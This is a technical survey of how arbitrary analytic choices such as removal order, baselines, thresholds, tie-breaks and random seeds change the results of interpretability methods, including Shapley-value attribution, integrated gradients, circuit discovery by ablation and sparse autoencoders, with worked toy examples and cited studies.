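# Order dependence and arbitrary tie-breaking in attribution, ablation and feature discovery

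## What an arbitrary choice is in an interpretability method

Interpretability is the field of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The people who build a network specify only how it learns, so researchers have to work out what it learned by measuring the finished model. Every method of measurement leaves some details to the user, such as which part of the model to remove first, what to put in its place, how large an effect must be to count, and which random number to start from. Often the research question doesn't determine any of these choices. A result is order-dependent if it changes when the same steps run in a different sequence, and changing the other details can affect a result in much the same way. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on which detail causes it.

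### Attribution, ablation and learned dictionaries

An attribution method gives each input feature, such as a word in a prompt or a column in a table, a score for how much it contributed to an output. Researchers also apply attribution to components inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists SHAP, LIME and saliency maps among the widely used techniques. Many attribution methods remove features and record how the output changes. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) breaks any such method into three choices: how to remove a feature (for example, by setting it to a default value or averaging over its possible values), which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects as one score per feature.

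Ablation applies the same idea inside the network. Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at each word. The numbers that a component outputs on a given input are its activation. To ablate a component is to replace its activation with zero, with a mean over many inputs, or with its value on another input, and to measure the effect. Activation patching is the general form of the procedure. Barez and colleagues write the importance of a set of components S on an input x as

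s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the model and M is a single number computed from its output, such as how strongly it prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The replacement usually comes from a run on a corrupted input, a prompt that differs from the original in some chosen piece of information.

Researchers can also patch a single edge, the connection that carries one component's output into another. With enough patching, they arrive at a circuit, a subgraph of components and edges that they say carries out a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). For the task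 of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

Dictionary learning starts from a different difficulty. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses the first one's activations in other units. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

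‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term measures the error of reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z belongs to a latent, which has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that varies with the input. Researchers hope that one latent will stand for one concept.

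### A result as the output of a pipeline

The result of each of these methods is a function of the model, the data and a list of choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) write out this function for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The pipeline scores each edge on each prompt, aggregates the scores over the prompts, typically by taking the mean, and then applies a selection rule with its own settings to choose a set of edges. They conclude that a circuit is "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline" and does not come from the model alone.

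In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) calls one complete set of analytic choices a specification. Each specification has eight entries: the discovery objective, the ablation operator, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, the seed and the granularity. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for analysts across the sciences, gives the example of a study with three ways to measure, two to process the data, three to model it and two to estimate, which makes 36 pipelines. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications for one model and one task.

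The order of steps is one of four kinds of choice that recur across the three families of method. ACDC tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output, so each test runs on a network that earlier deletions have altered. Conmy and colleagues let the user set the order in which the algorithm visits a component's inputs, and they report that this order affected the results in one case.

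The reference value stands in for a missing part. In attribution it is the baseline, an input that represents "feature absent". In ablation it is zero, the mean activation, or the activation from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer the last of these, citing Chan and colleagues' argument that zeros and means push the model too far from any state it could really be in.

A method needs a cut-off, and sometimes a tie-break, whenever it turns graded scores into a yes-or-no list. For example, it may include an edge in a circuit only if the edge's score passes a threshold or is among the k highest. If two edges tie for the last place, the method has to choose between them using something other than the score, such as their position in a file. Top-k SAEs have a built-in cut-off, since they keep only the k largest encoder values on each input and set the rest to zero.

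A random seed is a number that fixes the outcome of a random process, but which process it fixes depends on the method. An SAE's seed determines its initial weights. Mahale's seed determines which prompts are sampled. In some attribution methods, the seed determines which orderings of the features are tried. A claim that a result is "stable across seeds" therefore means little unless the author says which process the seed controls.

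### The smallest case of order dependence

Suppose a model has two inputs and outputs the larger one, max(x1, x2). Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Removing an input means setting it to 0. How much did each input contribute to the output?

Removing x1 alone leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, so x1 scores 0. By the same reasoning, x2 also scores 0. When the inputs are removed in sequence, the one removed last gets all the credit. Removing x1 first leaves the output at 1, so x1 scores 0. Removing x2 then takes the output from 1 to 0, so x2 scores 1. Starting with x2 swaps the scores. Averaging over the two orders gives each input one half.

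| Procedure | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each input alone | 0 | 0 |
| Remove x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | ½ | ½ |

This model is fully known, so more data would not help. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes the removal framework in more detail, observes that choosing how to remove features and which model behaviour to study lets an analyst probe the model on any subset of features. Here the output is 1 with both inputs present, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Every row of the table is consistent with these four values, and the rows differ only in how they reduce them to two.

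The four numbers show that either input is enough and neither is needed, but a single score per input cannot represent this. Averaging over orders removes the order dependence, but it gives each input one half, the same score it would get in a model whose output is (x1 + x2)/2. In that model, each input really does add its own share, and it scores one half in any order and under single removal as well. An algorithm that prunes one part at a time handles the tie more crudely, by dropping whichever input it tests first and keeping the other.

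### Choices that change the question

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so swapping heads 3 and 7, along with their weights, would not change the function the model computes. But Conmy and colleagues run ACDC from higher-numbered to lower-numbered heads. If renumbering the heads changed the circuit, the change would be due to the labels rather than to anything in the model. The numbering of latents in an SAE is also arbitrary, which is why a comparison of two dictionaries has to begin by matching their latents.

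The choice of reference value is different, because it determines which counterfactual is tested. For the sentence about the war, researchers built corrupted prompts that give the model no reason to avoid any particular two-digit ending. Patching a head with its activation from such a prompt isolates what the head carries about the starting year. Setting the head's output to zero removes everything it writes, including anything unrelated to years. A head could therefore matter a great deal under zero ablation and not at all under patching, and both findings would be correct.

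Psychologists face this problem in data analysis too. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts analytic decisions into three types. In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent for the purpose at hand, so the choice among them is arbitrary. In a Type N decision, the options are not equivalent, because they measure different things or because one measures the same thing better. The paper quotes Simonsohn and colleagues, who say of analyses with and without certain control variables that "they are different answers to different questions". In a Type U decision, nobody knows enough to tell whether the options are equivalent.

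Their simulation shows what happens when an analyst ignores the difference. They generated data in which inflammation had a direct standardised effect of 0.20 on depression, then crossed 19 predictors, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers, for a total of 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01. Much of the spread came from one control variable, fatigue, which tended to turn the estimate negative when included. After they sorted the decisions by type, twelve specifications remained, in two separate groups of six, one for each causal model the imagined researchers could not rule out. Most of the original spread came from mixing different questions, although it had looked like fragility.

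A change in results is plainly a defect only when the choice that caused it is arbitrary. If the options are equivalent for the question, two conflicting results cannot both answer it, and a reader who sees a single run cannot tell which one they were given. If the choice changes the question, a different result may be ordinary information about the model, and the fault, if any, lies with an author who doesn't say which counterfactual was meant. A choice is not arbitrary just because both options are defensible. Short and colleagues distinguish a defensible choice, which would pass peer review by itself, from an equivalent one, which an analyst could swap for another without changing what the study measures. Zero and mean ablation are both defensible, but swapping one for the other changes what the study measures.

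Méloux and colleagues distinguish two problems that can cause a defect of this sort. The first is estimator instability, part of which may come from finite samples or approximation, and which better methods could in principle reduce. The second is non-identifiability, where even infinite data would not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. The max example is non-identifiable because a rule that must select one sufficient input has two equally good options.

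Many real choices are hard to sort this way. Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to variables that should not affect the results, and they include random seeds, paraphrases of the input and small changes of hyperparameter. Initialisation seeds belong on that list, but a threshold belongs there less clearly, because lowering it should produce a larger circuit. It would be harder to justify a smaller circuit that was not contained in the larger one. ACDC's visiting order is partly arbitrary. Layers run in a fixed sequence, which could be a reason to test the later ones first, but there is no such reason to test head 7 before head 3 in the same layer.

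Corruption strength is the most instructive hard case. Méloux and colleagues corrupted some prompts by adding random noise to the model's representation of each word, and found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise. They write that varying the amount means "changing the experimental question", from what mediates small deviations to what mediates large ones. They also observe that practitioners might hope for a circuit that survives reasonable variation, and they count it as a finding that the circuit doesn't. Both positions hold up, because whether the strength is an arbitrary choice depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim is that certain edges mediate the effect of noise at strength 0.2, results at strength 2 don't affect it. But someone who writes "This is the circuit for the task", without specifying the noise, has treated its strength as arbitrary.

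### Measuring agreement between two results

For sets of edges the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Suppose a toy model has components a, b and c and an output o, with six possible edges: a→b, a→c, a→o, b→c, b→o and c→o. One analysis returns the circuit {a→b, a→c, b→o, c→o} and another returns {a→b, b→c, a→o, c→o}. They share two edges, a→b and c→o, and together use all six, so J = 2/6, or about 0.33.

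That number is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. Two sets of four edges drawn from six must share at least two, so 0.33 is the lowest possible value here, and random draws average slightly over one half. In a large network, 0.33 would be far above chance. For two random circuits of k edges each in a graph of |E| edges, the expected index is approximately k/(2|E| − k). Mahale applies this formula to GPT-2 Small, with 32,491 edges and a median circuit of 200, and gets 0.0031. The average overlap between the circuits in that study was 0.14, about 45 times the chance value.

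Mahale rightly does not find this reassuring. Two 200-edge circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.14 share about 49 edges, so three-quarters of each is missing from the other. Chance predicts roughly one shared edge, so it is easy to beat. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A 50-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge one scores only 0.25.

Comparing attribution scores requires measures that can account for order. Top-k overlap, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls feature agreement, is the number of features that appear in the top k of both explanations, divided by k. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only the features with the same rank in both. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement, the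 share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

These measures can give very different values for the same two rankings. Suppose one explanation ranks four features A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The top-2 overlap is 1, a perfect score. The top-1 overlap is 0, and so is rank agreement, since no feature keeps its place. Spearman's correlation is 0.6, and the fraction of pairs that keep their order is 0.67 (four of six). All of these figures also depend on having a strict ranking. In the max example, removing either input alone gives a score of 0, so the tie-break decides which feature is top-1.

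## Shapley values and the order in which features are added

In the max example, averaging over the two removal orders gave each input one half. The Shapley value does the same for any number of features, averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Attribution methods treat the input features as players and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, does this for single predictions.

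### The formula and its axioms

The definition starts from a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the features. In attribution, v(S) is usually the model's output when only the features in S are present, so it already includes a decision about what replaces the missing ones. Suppose the features enter one at a time in some order π, and let P(π, i) be the set of features that enter before feature i. With n features, the Shapley value of i is

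φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P(π, i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π, i))]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The bracket is the change in v when i enters, which is the same as the change when i leaves in the reverse order.

In *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024) give an example of how much a feature's contribution can depend on when it is added. Their regression has three correlated features, which together reach an R² of 0.92 on test data. Feature 1 raises R² by 0.81 if it enters first, by 0.23 if it enters after feature 2, and by 1.25 if it enters right after feature 3, which has a negative R² on its own. Its average contribution over the six orders is 0.59. If the features were uncorrelated, each would get the same credit in every order.

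An analyst who reports results from only one order has therefore determined those results by choosing the order. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, face this problem when they divide a change in a distribution among several causes by switching the causes on one at a time. They warn that such a procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary" and use the Shapley average instead.

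The average also has an axiomatic justification. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four conditions, which Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) set out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set of features (taking the value of the empty set as zero).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset of the others get the same score.
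- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each.

The credits from any single order satisfy efficiency, dummy and linearity, and so does any weighted average of them across orders. Requiring symmetry as well leaves only the equal-weight average.

### A game with three players

Let v(A) = v(B) = 6, v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 6 and v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 9, with the empty set worth 0. A and B duplicate each other, since having both is worth no more than having one. C is worth nothing alone but adds 3 to any group that already has A or B.

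| Order of entry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Every row sums to 9. A contributes 6 when it is added first, 9 when only C is added before it, and 0 whenever B is added before it. Its Shapley value is 3.5, which does not equal its contribution in any single order.

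### Equal weight on every order is a choice

Weighting the orders differently can change the scores. If the analyst uses only the three orders in which A precedes B, A scores 7, B scores 0 and C still scores 2. If C must enter first, A and B score 4.5 each and C scores 0. If C must enter last, all three players score 3. The scores add up to 9 in each case.

The argument for weighting orders unequally relies on knowledge that v does not contain. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that symmetry splits credit equally between redundant features even when one is known to cause the other. If A fully determines B, an analyst might want A to get all the credit. Their method puts weight only on orders in which known causes precede their effects.

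One experiment used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The experiment allowed only orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which leaves one order in 495. For the same network, sex had a relatively small score when all orders counted equally but the largest score of any feature under the restricted orders. This is because sex predicts later features such as marital status and occupation, and the restricted score counts what sex reveals before those features are known.

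However, an analyst with a complete causal graph would still have to choose the weights. Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite scheme, in which effects enter before their causes, so that credit goes to the most immediate influences.

A defender of symmetry can reply that if v treats A and B identically, any difference in their scores must come from knowledge outside v, and that this knowledge should be built into v instead. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) develops this reply. It keeps equal weight on all orders and defines v(S) as the average prediction after an intervention that sets the features in S to their observed values. Setting the season then changes the expected temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

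One of their examples separates the effect of the value function from the effect of the weights on orderings. A model predicts bike rentals as βx₂, where x₂ is temperature, and ignores the season x₁. Season affects temperature, so the expected temperature given the season is αx₁. A value function that ignores this link gives season a score of 0. The causal value function gives season ½αβx₁ when both orderings have equal weight, and putting all the weight on the ordering where season enters first doubles this to αβx₁.

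Heskes and colleagues also object that asymmetric scores are unstable. Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of two independent, evenly distributed binary inputs, so that it outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For an output of 1, each input scores ¼ under equal weights. If the first input is then declared a cause of the second, with a causal strength of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and ½ for the second, even though the data and the network are unchanged. This is a concern when the causal order is uncertain. Heskes and colleagues still allow that asymmetric weights, combined with their causal value function, may be preferable where the causes have a clear order in time. The *shapr* (2025) package for R and Python offers both approaches, and the user supplies the causal ordering.

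*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) keeps symmetry and gives up efficiency. The Shapley value can also be computed by averaging a feature's contributions separately for each size of the group it joins, and then averaging over sizes with equal weights. WeightedSHAP lets these weights differ. In the three-player game, A contributes 6 when it joins nobody, 4.5 on average when it joins one player and 0 when it joins two. C contributes 0, 3 and 3. C ranks last under equal weights, but if all the weight goes on joining two players, C ranks first with 3 and A and B score 0.

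Kwon and Zou drop efficiency because users often want only a ranking, and multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves a ranking intact. They use unequal weights because some group sizes are more informative than others, and some are harder to estimate. They simulated a linear model with 100 equally correlated features and measured how quickly revealing features from the highest score down recovered the prediction. With a correlation of 0.6, the total recovery error was 1.65 for the Shapley value and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP.

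WeightedSHAP chooses its weights to perform well on a user-supplied measure, here that same recovery error. As long as equal weights are among the candidates, it cannot do worse than the Shapley value on that measure. This replaces an arbitrary choice of weights with an arbitrary choice of measure, and Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure for attribution methods.

### Sampling the orders

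An analyst who accepts equal weights still has to compute the average. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Grouping the orders by subset reduces the work to about a million evaluations of v, which is still too many if each one runs a large model. The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one order of n features needs n + 1 evaluations and yields a contribution for every feature. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

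Estimating Shapley values from a sample of orders brings back a weaker form of order dependence. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) explains that the estimated scores add up to the correct total at any sample size, but that they depend on which orders were drawn, and this dependence disappears only in the limit of infinitely many samples. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

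In the three-player game, sampling error can reverse the ranking of A and C. In the six orders of the table, A's contribution minus C's is 3, 3, −3, −3, 9 and 0, which has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 4.15. After 10 random orders, the standard error of the mean difference is 4.15/√10, or 1.31, so the true gap is 1.14 standard errors from zero. On a normal approximation, the estimates rank C above A about one time in eight. This falls to about one time in thirty with 25 orders, and to less than one in five thousand with 100.

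A and B, by contrast, have equal true scores, so each is as likely as the other to come out ahead, whether the analyst draws 10 orders or 10 million. Drawing more orders narrows the gap between their estimated scores, but which one is higher remains just as random. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general result of this kind for rankings of correlated features.

### Reruns of the same text explanation

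KernelSHAP, another common estimator, samples subsets of features instead of orders. It evaluates the model on each sampled subset and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much these estimates depend on the sampling seed. They explained the outputs of two fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. One classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other, trained on the MNLI dataset, judges whether one sentence follows from another. For 500 texts from each dataset, they ran each estimator with five seeds and compared the word rankings. The trained model and the padding that replaced missing words stayed the same, so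 the differences come from sampling alone.

| Estimator | Seconds per Yelp review | Spearman correlation, Yelp | Shared top-5 words, Yelp | Spearman correlation, MNLI | Shared top-5 words, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 subsets | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 3.5 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 subsets | 33 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
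| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 123 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 184 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

Yang and colleagues report that the typical sample sizes in the literature are 25, 200 and 2,000 subsets. With 200 subsets, two runs on the same review share about one of their top five words. The 25 orders in the last row are a much larger sample than 25 subsets, because each order goes through every word of the text. On Yelp, the 25 orders give a more stable overall ranking than 8,000 subsets but a slightly less stable top five, so how stable an estimator appears depends partly on how agreement is measured.

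Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 words. Numerical error was a poor guide to stability. With 25 subsets on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rankings were almost unrelated. When all the scores are close to zero, they can change very little between runs and still change order.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict Shapley values directly from the text. It takes less than 50 milliseconds and gives the same output every time. But it learned from estimates based on 25 feature orders, so its consistency is not evidence that its scores are exact.

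### Getting more from each evaluation

Following each sampled order with its reverse avoids much of the sampling error. A feature that enters early in one order enters late in the other, so an unusually high contribution tends to be averaged with an unusually low one. In the three-player game, the orders form three such pairs. A's average lead over C is 1.5 in one pair, 0 in another and 3 in the third, so C can never come out ahead. Without pairing, a sample of 10 orders reversed A and C one time in eight. Five pairs require the same number of evaluations, but the worst outcome is a tie between A and C, with probability 1 in 243. Pairing does not make the ranking of A and B any less random.

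Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions among three or more features. The game fails this condition because v(ABC) is 9. If it were 12, any of the three pairs of an order and its reverse would give the exact scores of 4.5, 4.5 and 3. In one of the paper's examples, two features interact only with each other and three others interact in a more complicated way. A single pair of orders scored the first two exactly but gave one of the others 1.48 instead of its true value of 0.60.

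They also show that the errors of these estimators approach a normal distribution, and give its covariance matrix. Assessing the uncertainty in a ranking requires the covariances as well as the standard errors, because a ranking depends on differences between scores. In the game, treating A's and C's errors as independent would put the standard deviation of their difference at 3.91 per order, below the true 4.15.

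In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) give a general explanation of why pairing works. Any value function splits into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Adding a feature's contribution in one order to its contribution in the reverse order cancels the even part, which removes a source of noise.

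Pairing can still be a poor use of a fixed evaluation budget. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP has an asymptotic variance no larger than the unpaired version, but they compare n pairs with n single subsets, which gives the paired version twice as many evaluations. *Adalina* (2026) counts both members of a pair against the budget and derives an exact condition under which pairing helps its own subset-sampling estimator. When the condition fails, pairing can increase the error.

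Other methods choose the orders more carefully or fit a model to the evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues select orders that are well spread out, and the error of one of their algorithms is inversely proportional to the number of orders rather than to its square root. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) first learns an approximation to v whose Shapley values are easy to compute, then uses sampling to correct its errors. The variance of the estimate falls as the approximation improves.

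Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 evaluations per feature. Their own method, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part of the value function and had the best average rank, 1.5, against 5.6 for plain permutation sampling. On a health survey dataset with 79 features, its mean squared error was about 60 times smaller than that of permutation sampling, which would need roughly 60 times as many evaluations to match it. However, the regression-adjusted estimator was more accurate than OddSHAP on a text model with 14 features.

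Whether users benefit depends on their software's defaults. The R function *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight features, relative to a chosen background dataset. With more features, it samples until the estimates are precise enough and reports standard errors. An older version of the documentation for the Python package SHAP lists a default of 10 passes through the features, with error bounds switched off.

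### Variation that better sampling leaves in place

For a given value function v and equal weights on all orderings, every consistent estimator converges to the same scores as the number of samples grows. More samples reduce sampling error, but they don't test whether equal weights suit the question or whether v represents the absence of features in the right way.

A rerun can change the value function v without the user noticing, because SHAP commonly fills in missing features with values from a background sample of the data, and that sample may differ between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held trained models fixed and reran KernelSHAP with five different backgrounds of 100 rows each. For one neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual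 top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

Hwang and colleagues caution that their seed does not control every source of randomness in the explainer. But the credit dataset has only 10 features, which form 1,024 subsets, and the study let KernelSHAP use up to 1,024. Sampling of subsets can therefore have contributed little to the variation on this dataset. Most of it probably came from the background data, so a better choice of subsets would not have removed it. Selecting a more representative background helped, but the top feature still differed in 32.0% of comparisons.

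Replacing the background with a few cluster averages (the K-Means method) made reruns agree much more closely, but it also changed the scores. Hwang and colleagues compared each method's scores with those computed using the full training data as the background. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed by more than the study's reference level in 89% of comparisons under K-Means and 6% under random sampling.

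Language models that sample their output can make v itself random, so evaluating the same subset of a prompt twice can give different values. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that some of the Shapley axioms can then fail. For example, two interchangeable sentences in a prompt could receive different scores even if the analyst went through every order, because each evaluation draws a new output. Averaging several outputs per subset reduces the problem but requires more model runs.

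## Baselines, paths and replacement values

A network cannot run with part of its input missing, so any method that measures a part's contribution by removing it has to put something in its place. In a Shapley value, this choice is built into the value function v(S). Gradient-based attribution requires a baseline, which the user supplies, and a path along which the features move from the baseline to the input.

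### Integrated gradients and other paths

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes. A gradient taken at the input alone can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at x = 1 and staying there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and a score based on it would give x no credit for this rise.

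Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program sums the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

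The straight line is only one possible path. For any smooth path γ that starts at x′ and ends at x, the score of feature i is

Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ] γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which feature i is moving. If we add up these scores over all the features, the chain rule turns the sum inside the integral into the rate of change of F along the path. The total is therefore F(x) − F(x′), which depends only on the two endpoints. This property, called completeness, is the counterpart of efficiency for Shapley values.

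How the total is divided among the features depends on the path, because a feature's gradient can depend on the other features' values as it changes. If the features don't interact, each feature's gradient depends only on that feature's value, and every path gives the same scores.

Removal orders can also be described as paths. Switching features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values traces a path along the edges of a box, with one path for each order. With a single fixed baseline, a feature's Shapley value is its average attribution over these n! paths.

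### One function, many divisions

Let f(x, y) = xy², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output goes from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of credit to divide. The gradients are y² for x and 2xy for y.

On the straight line, both features equal α. The score of x is the integral of α², which is 1/3, and the score of y is the integral of 2α², which is 2/3. If x moves first, its gradient is zero because y is still 0, so its score is 0. Then y moves with x already at 1, and its score is 1. If y moves first, the score of x is 1 and the score of y is 0.

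| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x first, then y | 0 | 1 |
| y first, then x | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Curved paths can give x any score strictly between 0 and 1. If x follows αᵃ while y follows α, for some positive a, the score of x is a/(a + 2).

The straight line also causes a problem in the max(x1, x2) example from the start of this report, where both inputs move from 0 to 1. The inputs are equal at every point on the line, and max has no gradient where its inputs are equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use this case in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* to show that integrated gradients can be undefined.

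A program will usually return an answer anyway, determined by a convention about ties. The function max(x1, x2) can be written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. When x1 = x2, under the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. Writing the same function as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 swaps the scores. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation gives each input a score of one half.

### The case for the straight line

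Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line in two steps. They first cited a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, stating that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, which requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and their values match each other in both the input and the baseline. If one of two such features runs ahead of the other for part of a path, one can build a symmetric function that changes only during that part, and the path will give more credit to the feature that lags behind.

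Both steps had gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves noted that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms. They compared integrated gradients with the Shapley value on min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, which is smaller than x2 all along the straight line between those points, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They wrote that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

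Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that a 2022 paper by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn gave counterexamples to the first step. The corrected theorem needs one more axiom: if moving towards the input never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative score. Even then, the axioms allow any weighted average of paths on which no feature's value reverses direction, so every row of the xy² table satisfies them.

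Lerma and Lucas pointed out a gap in the second step in 2021. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have the same input value and the same baseline value. A method could follow the straight line to (1, 1) but move x first on the way to (1, 2), and still preserve symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Measuring y in units twice as large turns (1, 2) into (1, 1), so the path must have the same shape in both cases. They prove that, with this requirement, integrated gradients is the only symmetric method among those that use a single path without turning back.

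Only the theorem's restriction to a single path excludes the Shapley value, which is also symmetric and unaffected by changes of unit but averages over several paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say they prefer one path because it takes less computation. The difference can be large. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single removal order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients takes a few hundred.

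Two of their other theorems do exclude the Shapley value on principle. One relies on proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients divides the total of 64 into 16 and 48, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality makes sense when investors share the return on pooled money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning.

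Another theorem starts from products of powers. Integrated gradients divides the credit for such a product in proportion to the exponents, which is why x gets 1/3 of the credit for xy² and y gets 2/3. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it gives x₁ a share of 100/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the division by exponents more equitable.

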